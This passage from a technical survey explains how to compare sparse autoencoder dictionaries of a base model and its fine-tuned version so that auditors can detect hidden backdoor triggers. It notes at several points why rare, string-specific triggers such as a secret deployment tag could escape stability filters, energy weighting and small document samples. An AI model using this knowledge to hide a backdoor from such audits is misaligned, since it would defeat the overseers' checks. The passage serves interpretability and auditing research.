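The baseline includes both models because the fine-tuned model's activations may be easier or harder to decompose consistently. Suppose 65% of latents fail to match between checkpoints and 58% fail between seeds. The excess is 7 percentage points, or about 2,300 latents in a dictionary of 32,768.

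This subtraction estimates how much has changed, but it doesn't identify which 2,300 of the roughly 21,300 unmatched latents in this example reflect fine-tuning. It is also a poor test for small changes. If fine-tuning altered only ten features, the unmatched share would rise by 0.03 percentage points, probably too little to distinguish from the ordinary variation between seeds.

Training $k+1$ dictionaries with different seeds on each model makes it possible to test individual latents. A latent from one base dictionary is a good candidate for a lost feature if it has a match in all $k$ other base dictionaries and in none of $k$ dictionaries for the fine-tuned model. Swapping the two models in this test gives candidates for new features.

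The number of false alarms has a simple upper limit. Suppose fine-tuning changed nothing, and a given latent has probability $p$ of reappearing in any newly trained dictionary. The probability that it passes the test by chance is

$$p^k(1-p)^k \le \frac{1}{4^k},$$

because $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p=\tfrac12$, where it equals $\tfrac14$. For a dictionary of 32,768 latents, this gives the following limits on the expected number of false alarms.

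| $k$ | Dictionaries to train in total | Most false alarms to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8,192 |
| 3 | 8 | 512 |
| 5 | 12 | 32 |
| 8 | 18 | 0.5 |

The real numbers should be much lower, since the limit assumes that every latent has a reappearance rate of one half. In the GPT-2 experiment, most latents had rates close to 0 or 1, where a false alarm is unlikely. Two seeds per model are too few for a list of individual changes, but five or six would probably leave a list short enough to inspect. Some features on that list will reflect harmless effects of fine-tuning, so a harmless fine-tuned version is a useful comparison, as it was for the similarity scores in the previous section.

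The test discards every latent that doesn't reappear reliably, which is a serious weakness when an auditor is looking for hidden triggers. In the GPT-2 experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to a word's spelling rather than its meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. A latent for a secret deployment tag might well be rare and respond to an exact string, so the test could remove it along with the noise.

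Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable latents did little harm to reconstruction or next-token predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. But they measured this on ordinary web text, where a secret trigger would rarely appear. It seems better to keep the unstable latents on a second list than to discard them, and to check whether any fire strongly on text similar to the fine-tuning data.

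### When firing patterns and directions disagree

Even with enough seeds, the result depends on the choice of score. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) matched independently trained dictionaries across seven checkpoints of Pythia 160M and of Pythia 410M. They paired features between consecutive checkpoints using Hungarian assignment on the correlation of firing over 20,000 tokens, and accepted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. The checkpoints ran from the random starting weights to the finished model at step 143,000, so they covered pretraining rather than fine-tuning.

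They then followed about 50 latents in each model that kept a match through most checkpoints. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, these latents already fired on much the same tokens as at the end. But their decoder directions were still nearly unrelated to their final directions, and kept turning towards them for the rest of training.

The directions mattered for the model's predictions. When Stecher and colleagues put the directions from step 1,000 back into the dictionaries for the finished 160M model, its prediction loss rose by 0.96 nats, slightly more than the 0.90 nats from removing the latents.

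Matching step 1,000 to step 143,000 by firing patterns would make these features look unchanged, while matching by decoder similarity would show about 50 lost features and 50 new ones. In the first section's classification, these features write in a different direction. One can find such cases by pairing features by firing patterns and then comparing the directions within each pair. A rotation of the whole residual stream would also change these directions, so it helps to check whether a single rotation aligns most of them before treating each one as a separate change.

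Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning will also rotate features' decoder directions while leaving their firing patterns mostly intact, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, matching by direction alone will overstate the number of new features, and matching by firing patterns alone will miss changes in what features do.

It's unclear how much of the turnover in their study is seed noise. They trained each dictionary on only about 256,000 activations (4,000 steps of 64), whereas Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens and still matched fewer than half of their latents between seeds. An appendix to the study reports repeating the training with three more seeds for the smaller model and two for the larger. The number of long-lived latents varied by at most 12%, so the count seems stable, but each run could have found a different set of 50. The appendix doesn't give a match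 rate between seeds at the same checkpoint, which would settle the question.

Seed noise also affects the finding that features appear about 40 times faster per step in the first 1% of training than afterwards. The first comparison spans 1,000 steps, and the later ones span 9,000 to 40,000. If seed noise made the same number of features look new in every comparison, the rate of these false appearances per step would fall at least ninefold even if the model's learning didn't change. The raw counts also fell steeply, so the slowdown is probably real, but the factor of 40 may be too high.

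Stecher and colleagues ignored latents that fired on fewer than 0.5% of tokens, which matters more in an audit because it would exclude almost any rare trigger. They also linked matches into chains from one checkpoint to the next. With a correlation threshold of 0.5, the first and third latents in a chain can be uncorrelated. The direct comparison with the final checkpoint guards against this for the 50 long-lived latents, and an auditor with a series of checkpoints should make the same comparison.

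### Better scores and stricter rules

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, tried to improve the score itself. Their method, SAE Match, pairs latents from different layers of Gemma 2, a model from Google, but one could apply it to checkpoints too. In the dictionaries they used, each latent $j$ has a threshold $\theta_j$ and stays silent below it. Before matching, they fold this threshold into the encoder weights $e_j$ and the decoder direction $d_j$:

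$$e'_j = \frac{e_j}{\theta_j}, \qquad d'_j = \theta_j\, d_j.$$

The method rescales the encoder bias in the same way and sets the new threshold to 1, which leaves the dictionary's output unchanged. The length of $d'_j$ then reflects the typical scale on which the latent fires, which cosine similarity would ignore. Finally, the method looks for the one-to-one pairing with the smallest squared distance between the folded weights.

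A language model compared written descriptions of the paired latents and rated the pairs as more alike with folding than without. Matching on encoder weights alone worked poorly, while matching on decoder directions alone worked about as well as using both. The method also worked badly in roughly the first ten layers. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to dictionaries that differed in how many latents fired at once. When they chose dictionaries with more similar counts of active latents, the matched latents predicted the next layer's activations better. Keeping sparsity the same in both dictionaries therefore makes sense when comparing checkpoints.

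None of this shows that SAE Match lowers the seed baseline. Its dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, a public Google DeepMind collection. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in the collection started from the same random seed, and they think SAE Match's good matches probably depend on this.

An auditor could deliberately train both dictionaries from the same seed, since they are then more likely to end up with similar latents. But a baseline mismatch rate measured across different seeds would then be too high, and might hide real changes. The control would need to share the seed too, for example a dictionary trained from it on a harmless fine-tuned version of the model. A later section covers using a finished dictionary as the starting point.

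Another option is to accept fewer pairs. Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026), in *Med-SegLens*, compared models that outline tumours and other structures in brain scans, each trained on a different group of people. They matched encoder weights and decoder directions separately and kept a pair only if both matchings agreed and both cosines were at least 0.8. The models for adult and child patients shared 58.9% of their latents. The lowest share, 19.2%, was between the model trained on tumour patients in sub-Saharan Africa and the one trained on healthy people.

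Two different models shared more latents under this strict rule than two dictionaries for the same Pythia layer did under a looser one, but the settings differ too much for a direct comparison. A common starting point for the models or the dictionaries could also have raised the figure. Ahmed and colleagues report no repeat with different seeds on the same model, so it's unclear how much of the remaining 41.1% reflects the patients. Their rule gives 100% agreement between encoder and decoder matchings, compared with 98% to 99% for simpler methods, but only because it rejects every pair on which the two matchings disagree.

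A two-sided rule can't lower the seed baseline, since each extra condition leaves more latents unmatched. It does make the accepted pairs more credible, which helps an auditor set aside features that haven't changed, but it also lengthens the list of apparently new features.

Two latents that match closely in direction may still have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested this on DINOv2, an image model, by checking whether removing one latent of a matched pair changed the output in the same way as removing the other. The share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The study proposes reporting this share alongside the share with high cosine similarity, which would also be useful for comparing checkpoints.

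### More reproducible dictionaries

Changing how the dictionaries learn is a more direct way to lower the baseline. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several common designs on the same GPT-2 layer, with about 60 latents active per token. In the table below, "stable" latents reappeared in at least 95% of other runs and "unstable" ones in at most 5%.

| Type of dictionary | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
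|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty for firing | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Hierarchical TopK (one dictionary for several sparsity levels) | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The older ReLU design is by far the most reproducible, but it leaves about 17% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11% for TopK. A feature that fine-tuning added could be in that unexplained part. JumpReLU looks like a reasonable compromise, since it has about a third as many unstable latents as TopK and reconstructs the activations almost as well. Longer training also helps, but with TopK the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

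Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, constrain the encoder instead. In an ordinary dictionary, a latent's encoder weights and decoder direction can point in quite different ways. Brzozowski and Chung force their dot product to equal 1 for every latent:

$$e_j \cdot d_j = 1.$$

This removes some of the freedom that lets different seeds reach different solutions. In dictionaries of about 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, the method raised the average cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbour in a dictionary with another seed, and nearly eliminated latents that never fire. Brzozowski and Chung don't report what share of latents crossed a threshold of 0.7, and the average can rise without many doing so. The method therefore probably lowers the baseline, but by an unknown amount.

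Brzozowski and Chung also warn about archetypal autoencoders, another design proposed for stability. They attribute the close match between its dictionaries to a shared initialization, as in Gemma Scope. To show that a design is more stable, researchers need to vary every part of the starting point.

In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) train dictionaries with a penalty that discourages spreading one concept over several latents with similar directions. The penalty reduces splitting and absorption. In five runs with different seeds, the average absorption rate was 6.6%, compared with 19.1% for a standard TopK variant. The runs produced similar benchmark scores, but Jin and colleagues didn't match latents between them, and dictionaries with equally low absorption can still contain different latents.

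There is also some reason to doubt that reducing absorption would lower the baseline much. Paulo and Belrose found no sign of absorption in their Pythia dictionaries, even though 58% of the latents had no match. They caution that the available test may not suit the part of the model they studied. Still, absorption tends to increase with longer training, while the mismatch between seeds decreased.

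*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) replaces the encoder with a search for the best sparse combination of latents for each activation. Across four language and vision settings, this improved the consistency of dictionaries between seeds by 17.6% over the average of six types of autoencoder. Even if that meant 17.6 percentage points more matched latents, a shared portion of 42% would rise only to about 60%, leaving about 13,000 latents unmatched in a dictionary of 32,768.

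Pooling dictionaries may be the most promising approach for an audit. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from many seeds, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new dictionary of 16,384 latents with those that had reappeared most often. After brief further training, it had far fewer unstable latents than a standard TopK dictionary and explained about as much variance. An auditor who has already trained several dictionaries per checkpoint could build a pooled dictionary for each model with little extra training, then match the pooled dictionaries. However, selecting the most reproducible latents again makes rare triggers easier to miss, so the auditor would still need to check the discarded latents separately.

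## Sharing a feature among several partners with optimal transport

One-to-one matching can't record that one latent corresponds to two in the other checkpoint. In the previous section's example, latents A and B both resembled latent 1, so one of them was left without a good partner. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material with the least total work, removes this restriction by giving each latent an amount of weight that can be split among several partners.

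Standard optimal transport must assign all of each latent's weight, so even a latent with no real counterpart gets partners. This makes new features harder to find.

### Weights, costs and plans

Let the base dictionary have latents with weights $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and the fine-tuned model's dictionary have latents with weights $b_1, \dots, b_n$. Each set of weights adds up to 1. The cost $c_{ij}$ is low if latents $i$ and $j$ are alike and high if they aren't. A transport plan is a table $P$ whose entry $P_{ij}$ is the amount of weight that moves from $i$ to $j$. The optimal plan solves

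$$\min_{P \ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}P_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j P_{ij} = a_i, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = b_j.$$

Khosla and Williams compare this to shipping goods between warehouses. Every sender must ship all its stock, every receiver must get exactly what it ordered, and a sender may split its stock among several receivers.

Suppose latents A and B have weights 0.6 and 0.4, and latents 1 and 2 have weights 0.5 each. The transport cost per unit of weight is 0 from A to 1 and from B to 2, and 1 for the other two routes. Latent 1 can receive only 0.5 of A's weight, so the remaining 0.1 goes to latent 2, along with all of B's 0.4. The total cost is 0.1.

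Exact solutions take a long time to compute for large dictionaries. Li, Grandvalet and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Transfer by Optimal Transport*, put the running time at roughly the cube of the number of units, times a logarithm. Most applications therefore add a smoothing term:

$$\min_{P}\ \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}P_{ij} + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{a_i b_j},$$

with the same constraints. The new term is smallest when $P_{ij} = a_i b_j$, which means that every latent's weight is spread over the whole of the other dictionary. A large $\varepsilon$ pushes the plan towards this spread, and a small one leaves it close to the exact optimum.

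Sinkhorn iteration is a simple way to solve the smoothed problem. It starts with a table of the numbers $e^{-c_{ij}/\varepsilon}$ and multiplies each row by whatever factor gives it the right sum. Then it does the same for each column. This changes the row sums, so the method keeps alternating between rows and columns until both sets of sums are right.

In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the table starts with 1 for the free routes and $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ for the others. After the first pass over the rows it is

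$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.528 & 0.072 \\ 0.048 & 0.352 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns add up to 0.576 and 0.424 instead of 0.5 each, so they need rescaling too. The process converges to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.474 & 0.126 \\ 0.026 & 0.374 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The transport cost is now 0.152. Some of B's weight goes to latent 1, unlike in the exact plan, so here B appears to have two partners only because of the smoothing. Li and colleagues avoided plain Sinkhorn iteration for this reason and used a variant that converges to the exact solution.

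### Equal weights

The simplest choice is to give every unit in a model the same weight. Khosla and Williams do this for neurons, then find the transport plan that minimizes the sum of squared distances between activation patterns, weighted by the plan. They call the square root of that minimum the soft matching distance. If both models have the same number of units, the best plan is the one-to-one matching that Hungarian assignment finds, barring ties. So for two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each, soft matching wouldn't share any latent among several partners. Sharing requires dictionaries of different sizes or latents of different weights.

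When the dictionaries differ in size, some latents must be shared among several partners, whether or not the sharing reflects anything in the models. Suppose the base dictionary has latents A and B, and the other has exact copies of both plus a third latent that resembles neither. A and B have weight 1/2 each, but each copy can receive only 1/3, so the remaining 1/6 from each goes to the third latent.

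Soft matching still has an advantage over nearest-neighbour scores. Khosla and Williams point out that averaging each unit's best match makes a wide network look similar to almost anything. In their example, two small networks have nothing in common, yet both get a perfect score against a third network twice their size. For the same reason, an auditor who trained a larger dictionary on the fine-tuned model could wrongly conclude that the model had lost nothing in fine-tuning.

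*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the idea to whole networks by matching layers and neurons at the same time. Layers usually already match between two checkpoints, so this would mainly help if fine-tuning had moved a feature to a different layer.

### Weights from activation energy

Suvorikova and colleagues designed their version for sparse autoencoders. They weight each latent by its energy, the average of its squared firing strength, as a share of the dictionary's total:

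$$a_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]}{\sum_l \mathbb{E}[z_l^2]}.$$

Their costs come from the activation similarity defined in the first section:

$$c_{jk} = 2\,(1 - \rho_{\mathrm{act}}(j,k)).$$

The cost is 0 for two latents that always fire together in fixed proportion and 2 for two that never do. It requires only that both dictionaries process the same text, so the same formula would work for two checkpoints. (A variant called Gromov–Wasserstein distance, covered in the next section, needs no costs between latents of different dictionaries.)

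One plan then gives both an overall result and a breakdown by latent:

$$D = \sum_{j,k} c_{jk}P_{jk} = \sum_j a_j d_j, \qquad d_j = \sum_k \frac{P_{jk}}{a_j}\,c_{jk}.$$

The total $D$ measures how far apart the dictionaries are. Latent $j$ contributes $a_j d_j$ to $D$, where $d_j$ is the average cost of matching latent $j$ to its partners. The share of latent $j$'s weight that goes to latent $k$ is $P_{jk}/a_j$.

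Weighting latents by energy can reveal a change that doesn't show up in similarity scores. If fine-tuning made a latent fire twice as strongly on the same tokens, its activation similarity to the old version would still be 1, and its decoder direction could be identical. But its energy would quadruple, and the extra weight would have to come from other latents, usually at a high transport cost. This could help an auditor who suspects that a model now relies more on a concept it already had.

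The weights are less helpful for rare features. A latent that fires with strength 1 on half of all tokens has an energy of 0.5, while one that fires with strength 10 on one token in 100,000 has an energy of 0.001. Even a complete mismatch for the rare latent would barely change $D$. The average cost $d_j$ doesn't shrink with the latent's weight, so an auditor should rank latents by $d_j$ as well as by $a_j d_j$.

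### Why decoder, activation and causal similarity can disagree

The plan depends on which kind of similarity sets the costs. The first section showed that latents can agree completely in direction and not at all in when they fire, or the reverse. Suvorikova and colleagues also define a third measure, causal similarity, which compares what happens to the model's output when one removes each latent's contribution. If $F$ stands for the part of the model between this layer and the output, removing latent $j$ changes the output by

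$$e_j = F(a - z_j d_j) - F(a),$$

where $a$ is the activation and $d_j$ now stands for the latent's decoder direction, as in the first section. Causal similarity is the cosine between two such changes, taken over the whole body of text. If $F$ is roughly linear, so that it acts on small changes like a fixed matrix $J$, the measure splits into two factors:

$$s_{\mathrm{caus}}(j,k) \approx \rho_{\mathrm{act}}(j,k)\,\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k).$$

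The second factor compares the two directions after the later layers have transformed them, which can greatly change the angle between them. For example, two latents that always fire together, with directions proportional to $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$, have a decoder similarity of 0.98. But if the later layers depend only on the second coordinate, the latents push the output in opposite directions, and their causal similarity is −1. Two perpendicular directions can also have the same effect on the output.

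The formula also implies that latents that rarely fire together can't have high causal similarity, at least where the linear approximation holds. But high activation similarity is only weak evidence that their effects agree.

Fine-tuning can also change the later layers. A latent could then fire on the same tokens and add the same direction as before, but affect the output differently. A transport plan based on co-firing would not show this change. Only experiments that intervene on the latent could reveal it, and a later section covers those.

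Decoder similarity and activation similarity also disagree in real dictionaries. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five dictionaries with different seeds on TinyStories-1M, a tiny model that writes children's stories. Only about 1% of latents had a counterpart in another dictionary with decoder similarity above 0.7, while about 30% had one with activation similarity above 0.7.

### What the plans showed between seeds

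The five TinyStories dictionaries each had only 64 latents, 16 of which fired on any given token. Suvorikova and colleagues compared them on 768 excerpts from stories about animals and 768 from stories about families. They then trained larger dictionaries, with 3,072 or 6,144 latents, on GPT-2, Pythia 160M and a larger TinyStories model.

In the small model, latent 21 in one dictionary and latent 13 in another both fired on words such as "mom", "dad" and "my". On the family stories, the transport plan sent 98.75% of latent 21's weight to latent 13, but this made up only 54.76% of latent 13's weight, so latent 21 had only about 55% as much weight as latent 13. The rest of latent 13's weight came from other latents in the first dictionary. A one-to-one matching would probably have paired latents 21 and 13 without showing that latent 13 also overlaps with these others.

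Suvorikova and colleagues acknowledge that these fractions can't establish that two latents mean the same thing. The fractions depend on the transport costs, the text and the amount of smoothing.

The cost breakdown also shows which latents differ between the dictionaries. For the three larger models, Suvorikova and colleagues ranked latents by energy on a separate set of documents and divided them into groups. The top group, with about 50% of the energy, accounted for 16% to 29% of the transport cost. The bottom group had about 10% of the energy but accounted for 28% to 40% of the cost.

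The top groups contained only 2 to 16 latents out of thousands. These latents fired in most documents, often on punctuation and common function words. Half of the energy weight in these comparisons therefore belongs to latents that an auditor would probably find uninteresting. The high cost of the bottom group fits the previous section's finding that latents that don't reappear between seeds tend to be rare. It also makes a low-energy latent with a high cost weak evidence that fine-tuning changed the model, since many such latents appear when the model hasn't changed.

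### Effects of topic, smoothing and sample size

The same dictionaries looked further apart on some topics than on others. In the small model, the average cost between seeds was 1.028 on animal stories and 1.054 on family stories, about 2.6% higher. The cost was higher on family stories for all 190 pairs among the 20 dictionaries. About 64% of the difference came from changes in the weights and 36% from changes in how the latents fired together.

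The transport plan also helped locate the difference. Suvorikova and colleagues picked the ten latents that contributed most on half of the documents, and these ten made up 17% of the difference on the other half. The latents for family words raised the transport cost on family stories, while latents for punctuation and animals lowered it.

The topic effect wasn't detected in the three larger models. With ten seeds for each model, the 95% confidence intervals for the difference all included zero. In GPT-2 this was partly because two changes cancelled out. The weights lowered the cost on family stories, while the firing patterns raised it by about as much. The total cost can therefore stay the same between two kinds of text, or between two stages of training, even when its parts change in opposite directions.

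Smoothing had a much larger effect than topic. A good check is to compare a dictionary with itself, where all the weight should stay on the matching latent at zero transport cost. The table shows how much of the weight stayed there in the small model, and the effective number of partners per latent when comparing dictionaries from different seeds.

| $\varepsilon$ | Weight on the correct partner, same dictionary | Effective partners per latent, different seeds |
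|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100% | 2.7 |
| 0.10 | 99.8% | 5.7 |
| 0.20 | 93.3% | 14.3 |
| 0.30 | 68.8% | 24.0 |
| 0.60 | 20.8% | 39.3 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.30$, the setting used for the main topic comparison, the transport cost between a dictionary and itself was about 0.38. Smoothing could therefore account for more than a third of the 1.03 transport cost between seeds. The average latent had 24 effective partners out of a possible 64, but this doesn't mean it had 24 related features.

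A setting that works for one model may fail for another. At $\varepsilon = 0.10$ the small model's dictionaries passed the check almost perfectly, but in Pythia 160M only 28% to 29% of the weight stayed on the correct partner. Before claiming that a latent now has several counterparts, researchers should show that the same settings recover a single counterpart when they compare a dictionary with itself.

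Setting $\varepsilon$ as low as possible can make the plan more sensitive to errors in the costs. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that if every cost is off by at most $\delta$, the entries of the plan change by at most $2\delta/\varepsilon$ in total. With errors of 0.01, that bound is 0.2 at $\varepsilon = 0.10$ but 2 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which is the largest possible difference between any two plans. Less smoothing therefore requires more text to estimate the costs more precisely.

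They also derive confidence intervals for the costs and fractions to account for variation between samples of documents. In simulations with well-behaved data, the 95% intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time. Then they added a type of document that made up 0.5% of the population but strongly affected the results. The intervals then contained the true values only 27.5% of the time with 64 documents per sample, 72% with 256, and 93.5% with 4,096.

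The intervals failed because many samples contained no document of the rare type. This happened in 145 of the 200 samples of 64 documents, and the intervals failed in all 145. Resampling a set of documents can't produce a type that the set doesn't contain. If a trigger phrase appeared in one document in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 documents would miss it about 90% of the time, and the resulting interval could be narrow and wrong.

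The intervals also treat the dictionaries as fixed. In the small model with five seeds, the standard error from the choice of seeds was about twice that from the choice of documents (0.0038 against 0.0018), so an auditor would need several dictionaries per checkpoint here too.

### Comparing features by the contexts where they fire

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) uses transport to measure how alike two latents are, rather than to move weight between latents. It represents each latent as a cloud of 500 points, which are the model's internal states at the tokens where the latent fires most strongly. Each point is weighted by how strongly the latent fires there. The distance between two latents is the transport cost of moving one cloud onto the other.

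This works only if the two clouds lie in the same space. Cao and colleagues match latents between layers of one model, so they take the internal states for both latents from the same layer. Two latents that never fire on the same token have an activation similarity of 0, but they can still be close under this measure if they fire in similar contexts.

They tested this on Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 by finding the best match for 100 randomly chosen latents in each comparison. The table shows the percentage of matches rated "similar". The "average context" method replaces each cloud with its average point, so it uses the shared space without optimal transport.

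| Layers compared | Transport | Average context | Decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 55.2 | 20.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 39.6 | 10.0 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 66.2 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 22.4 | 20.0 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 19.6 | 12.4 |

In Gemma, the method does far better than decoder cosine. But using only the average point works about as well as using the full cloud, and better for layers 12 and 25, so most of the gain seems to come from comparing contexts in a shared space. Even a single token per latent gave 37.6% for the adjacent Gemma layers.

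A language model, gpt-oss-120b, rated the matches by describing each latent and then judging whether the two descriptions were similar. As the previous section explained, descriptions can look convincing even for latents that mean little. The reported margins of error, mostly 2 to 3 points, cover only how much the judge's ratings varied over five rounds. With 100 latents, choosing different ones could easily shift a score by another 5 points. A run with the same settings in a separate experiment scored 37.6% for layers 12 and 25 instead of 33.6%.

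Two other tests don't depend on the judge. Cao and colleagues replaced the latents in one layer with their matches and measured how well the model still predicted text. For the adjacent Gemma layers, the loss was 2.74784 with transport and 2.74774 with decoder cosine, so this test barely distinguishes a method with 58.6% similar matches from one with 20.4%. They also asked ten volunteers to compare matches for latents involved in single-digit addition, and the volunteers clearly preferred the transport matches without knowing which method produced them. This is better evidence that transport picks up fine distinctions, though it covers only one narrow task in one layer.

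Transport's advantage over decoder cosine may be smaller between checkpoints. The Gemma dictionaries came from MLP outputs, while the GPT-2 ones came from the residual stream, which carries much of its content from one layer to the next in the same directions. That probably explains why decoder cosine did nearly as well as transport for adjacent GPT-2 layers. A base model and its fine-tuned version also share their axes, so comparing them at the same layer may be more like the GPT-2 case.

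An auditor must also choose which model's internal states to use. If the base model never learned to distinguish a deployment tag from other bracketed text, then in its space a new latent for the tag would look like an old latent for brackets. The auditor could instead join the two models' states into one longer vector, much as Cao and colleagues join the states of all layers in another experiment.

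When matching layers, Cao and colleagues pair each latent only with its nearest partner. But they also use the same kind of distance to group latents that play similar roles in a model's computation, so the distances can be used to identify several latents that share a role. They could also serve as the transport costs in a plan like that of Suvorikova and colleagues, which would also specify how much weight each partner gets.

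### A new feature with borrowed ancestors

In a small example, fine-tuning adds one feature. The base dictionary has two latents with weights 0.55 and 0.45. The fine-tuned model's dictionary has the same two latents, now with weights 0.5 and 0.4, and a new one with weight 0.1. The transport cost is 0 between the two versions of an old latent, 1.5 between one old latent and the other, and 1.9 from either old latent to the new one.

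The cheapest plan is as follows.

| | Old latent 1 | Old latent 2 | New latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base latent 1 (0.55) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Base latent 2 (0.45) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The total cost is $0.1 \times 1.9 = 0.19$. The new latent has almost nothing in common with either old latent, even though its fractions are one half for each. It gets weight from them only because the rules require all the weight to go somewhere and every latent to be filled.

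The costs do reveal the problem, since all the weight that reaches the new latent has a cost of 1.9 out of a possible 2. Suvorikova and colleagues define a statistic for this, the share of a latent's weight that goes to partners below a chosen cost. With a limit of 1, it would be 0% for the new latent and about 90% for each base latent. Publishing the fractions without the costs would be misleading.

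Unbalanced transport deals with the problem directly by letting some weight stay where it is, for a price. In the version that *Learning Partial Graph Matching via Optimal Partial Transport* (2024) uses to match graphs in which some nodes have no counterpart, the optimization itself determines how much weight moves. One form of this charges $\lambda$ for every unit left over on either side:

$$\min_{P \ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}P_{ij} + \lambda\Big(1 - \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\Big) + \lambda\Big(1 - \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\Big).$$

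The row and column sums may now fall below $a_i$ and $b_j$ but not exceed them. The two penalties are equal here because both dictionaries have a total weight of 1. Moving one more unit of weight from $i$ to $j$ adds $c_{ij}$ to the objective and removes $2\lambda$ in penalties, so no weight moves between latents with $c_{ij} > 2\lambda$.

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the cut-off is 1. The old latents keep their zero-cost matches, and the new latent stays unmatched. The plan leaves 0.1 of the mass unmatched on each side, so the total cost is 0.10 instead of 0.19. An auditor would correctly list the new latent as having no counterpart.

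A softer version lets the sums differ from $a$ and $b$ in either direction and penalizes the difference with a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. *Model alignment using inter-modal bridges* (2025) explains that this becomes ordinary transport as the penalty grows without limit. The softer version rarely produces exact zeros. In the example, with a penalty of 0.5 on each side and no smoothing, the new latent would still receive about 2% of its weight from an old one. That is small enough to ignore here, but in a dictionary with thousands of latents it would be harder to decide which links to ignore.

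Unbalanced transport still leaves 0.05 of each base latent unmatched, about 9% of one and 11% of the other, as if fine-tuning had weakened them. Converting energies to shares may cause this. If the old latents had energies of 55 and 45 in both models and the new latent added 11, the shares of the old ones would fall to about 0.50 and 0.41 even though neither had changed. Unbalanced transport doesn't require equal totals, so one could use the raw energies instead, which would leave only the new latent with unmatched weight. The two models' activations would have to be on the same scale, which one would need to check first.

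Choosing $\lambda$ means setting an arbitrary threshold, as in one-to-one matching. A cut-off at an activation similarity of 0.7 corresponds to a cost of 0.6 and a $\lambda$ of 0.3. If the cut-off is too strict, the narrow pieces of a latent that has split will look new, and if it is too lenient, new latents will again be assigned ancestors. It would be sensible to try several values of $\lambda$ and, for each, subtract the unmatched weight between seeds from the unmatched weight between checkpoints. The seed comparison matters as much here as before, since two dictionaries for the same model may share as little as 42% of their latents.

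*Unbalanced CO-Optimal Transport* (2022) gives some evidence from biology that this works when only some features have counterparts. It matched ten proteins on the surface of cells to the genes that encode them. One test left out half of the correct genes, and another placed the correct genes among the 50 whose activity varied most. The unbalanced method gave better matches overall than the balanced one. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that an unbalanced version of their plan is also stable when the costs contain small errors, but their experiments use only the balanced version.

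### Evidence from fine-tuned models

In the two main studies, Suvorikova and colleagues compare dictionaries that differ in their random seed while the model stays the same, and Cao and colleagues compare layers of the same model. Neither study compares a base model with its fine-tuned version, so how well transport would find the effects of fine-tuning is an open question.

The closest thing to a direct test is the older study by Li and colleagues, who used transport between the neurons of an image classifier before and during fine-tuning. To limit how far the model drifted, they added the transport cost to the training loss. Average accuracy over five tasks, such as recognizing types of aircraft or breeds of dog, was 82.2% without any penalty, 84.0% with a penalty that compared each neuron with its own earlier version, and 84.7% when the transport plan could also match it with a different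 neuron.

The small extra gain might mean that a few neurons exchange roles during fine-tuning, but most of the gain came from two of the five tasks. Li and colleagues also matched equal numbers of equally weighted neurons before and after fine-tuning, so the optimal plan was essentially one-to-one and the study did not test sharing. They measured accuracy but did not check whether the plan correctly identified what had changed.

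No one seems to have published a test of transport between the dictionaries of a language model before and after fine-tuning. A useful test would start with a model that researchers had trained to have a known hidden behaviour. They could train several dictionaries on each checkpoint and compute unbalanced transport plans on text that includes the behaviour's trigger. They could then check whether the latent for the trigger had no match between checkpoints but matched latents in other dictionaries for the fine-tuned model.

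## Matching by relations between features: graph matching

Graph matching can work with only the scores between latents in the same dictionary, whereas every method so far needs a score between a latent in one dictionary and a latent in the other. It treats each dictionary as a graph, with latents as nodes and edges weighted by, for example, how much two latents fire together. It then looks for the pairing between the two dictionaries that best preserves the edge weights. If latents for French text and for accented letters fire together in the base model, their partners should fire together in the fine-tuned one.

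Graph matching can pair features from dictionaries that share neither text nor coordinates. However, several pairings often fit the relations equally well, and a base model and its fine-tuned version usually allow more direct comparisons.

### Two ways to state the problem

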